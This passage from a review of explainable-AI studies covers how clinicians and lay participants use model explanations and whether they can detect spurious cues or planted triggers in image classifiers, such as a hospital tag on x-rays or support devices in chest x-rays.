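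Players made 72 apparent corrections to the less accurate model and 11 to the accurate one. Over time, they made fewer changes to correct concepts but kept correcting the wrong ones. People can evidently spot a wrong concept when they can read the right answer from the picture, which anyone who can add up cards could do here. However, 29 of the 52 players with sliders never used them.

This experiment did include people who saw only the model's advice. Showing the concepts raised the share of best moves from 85% to 91% with the accurate model, and from 78% to 81% with the less accurate one. Across both models, the improvement was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Using the sliders did not significantly increase the share further.

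### Rejecting a good answer because of an odd explanation

An expert who distrusts a strange explanation may reject a correct decision. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations were heat maps and similar-looking parts of training images, not named concepts.

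The experts' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with its explanations, though the last improvement wasn't significant. The model's own error was only 9.4 days, so on average the experts would have done better by copying its estimates.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether each clinician was right to rely on the model. Suppose a sonographer first estimates 26 weeks and the model estimates 29. If the true age is 30 weeks, the model is closer, so moving towards its estimate is appropriate and keeping the first estimate is under-reliance. If the true age is 25 weeks, moving towards the model is over-reliance. This measure doesn't depend on an arbitrary rule for when an estimate counts as correct. Clinicians relied appropriately on 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them, which is not a significant difference. With explanations,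 their confidence rose slightly, but their trust, if anything, fell.

The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. Six of the ten became more accurate, and four became less accurate. One of the four agreed with 97% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 69% afterwards. This clinician, whose average error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another found that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the image. These criticisms of the explanations may have been fair, but the model's estimates were usually better than the clinicians' own.

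Nicolson and colleagues cite a study on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to make worse decisions.

### A false cue that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people notice when a model relies on something missing from the explanation, which none of the studies above did. They planted false cues in the training images. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand x-rays of children before puberty, so that a model could recognise the age group by the tag. Other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

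The researchers first checked that each model used its cue. They took images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class. They classified a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations from TCAV, and others saw heat maps, influential training images or only the predictions. Only one group knew that there might be false cues. None of the explanations helped the group that didn't know. In the group that did, the researchers found evidence that only TCAV helped, and only when the cues were visible.

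TCAV's results make sense because it tests only concepts that someone has chosen. An analyst who doesn't suspect the hospital tag might test 30 medical concepts and get 30 sensible scores without finding the tag. However, willingness to recommend a model is an indirect measure of detection, and few dermatologists would have the same background as these participants. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown false cues, though someone would still have to recognise them. It also proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal such cues.

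Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, describes a test of whether people could use concept explanations to identify triggers that competition organisers had planted in an image classifier. A fork, for instance, could make the classifier label a picture as a cicada, whatever else the picture showed. Nicolson's method took a long list of concepts written by a language model and ranked highest those to which the altered classifier was more sensitive than a normal one. Online workers saw the top five concepts for a class and had to choose the trigger from eight options. They were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. For four of the 12 triggers, only 8% chose correctly.

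The researchers found all four of the competition's secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They started from concepts that looked out of place and tried related words until they saw a pattern, so people can find a cue without knowing in advance what it is. But the researchers knew which classes had a trigger and could query the model, while the workers had only five words to go on. A doctor reading a finished explanation likewise has only that explanation to go on, and usually nobody has told her that there is a cue to find.

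### What specialists can catch

Specialists do have an advantage when a concept is visibly absent or makes no medical sense. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the system's most common reason for calling a lesion a harmless mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. The dermatologists who labelled the training images already knew each diagnosis, and one of them had used this label for most of the moles. Many participants didn't agree with this reason, which is a poor one because a doctor can apply the label only after ruling out melanoma.

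In the same study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). The group that lost the most accuracy said they rarely used dermoscopy. Together with the doctors' corrections in Furby and colleagues' study, these results support having specialists review concepts they can look for in the image. The evidence is weaker for reviewers with little experience of those concepts.

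A specialist could also recognise a false cue if it appears among the concepts. Nicolson trained a model on chest x-rays after removing every patient who had atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. The model could then use the devices as a sign of atelectasis. Nicolson ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how strongly they raised the model's score for the condition. The top five were all about devices, and only 4% of the top 50 related to atelectasis, compared with 56% for a model trained on the full data.

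No radiologists took part in this test, but one would surely object to a model that diagnosed atelectasis (a collapsed lung) from a pacemaker. But she would need to see more than the highest-ranked sentence, because even for the model trained on the full data, that sentence described a feeding tube. The difference between the models became clear only further down the list.
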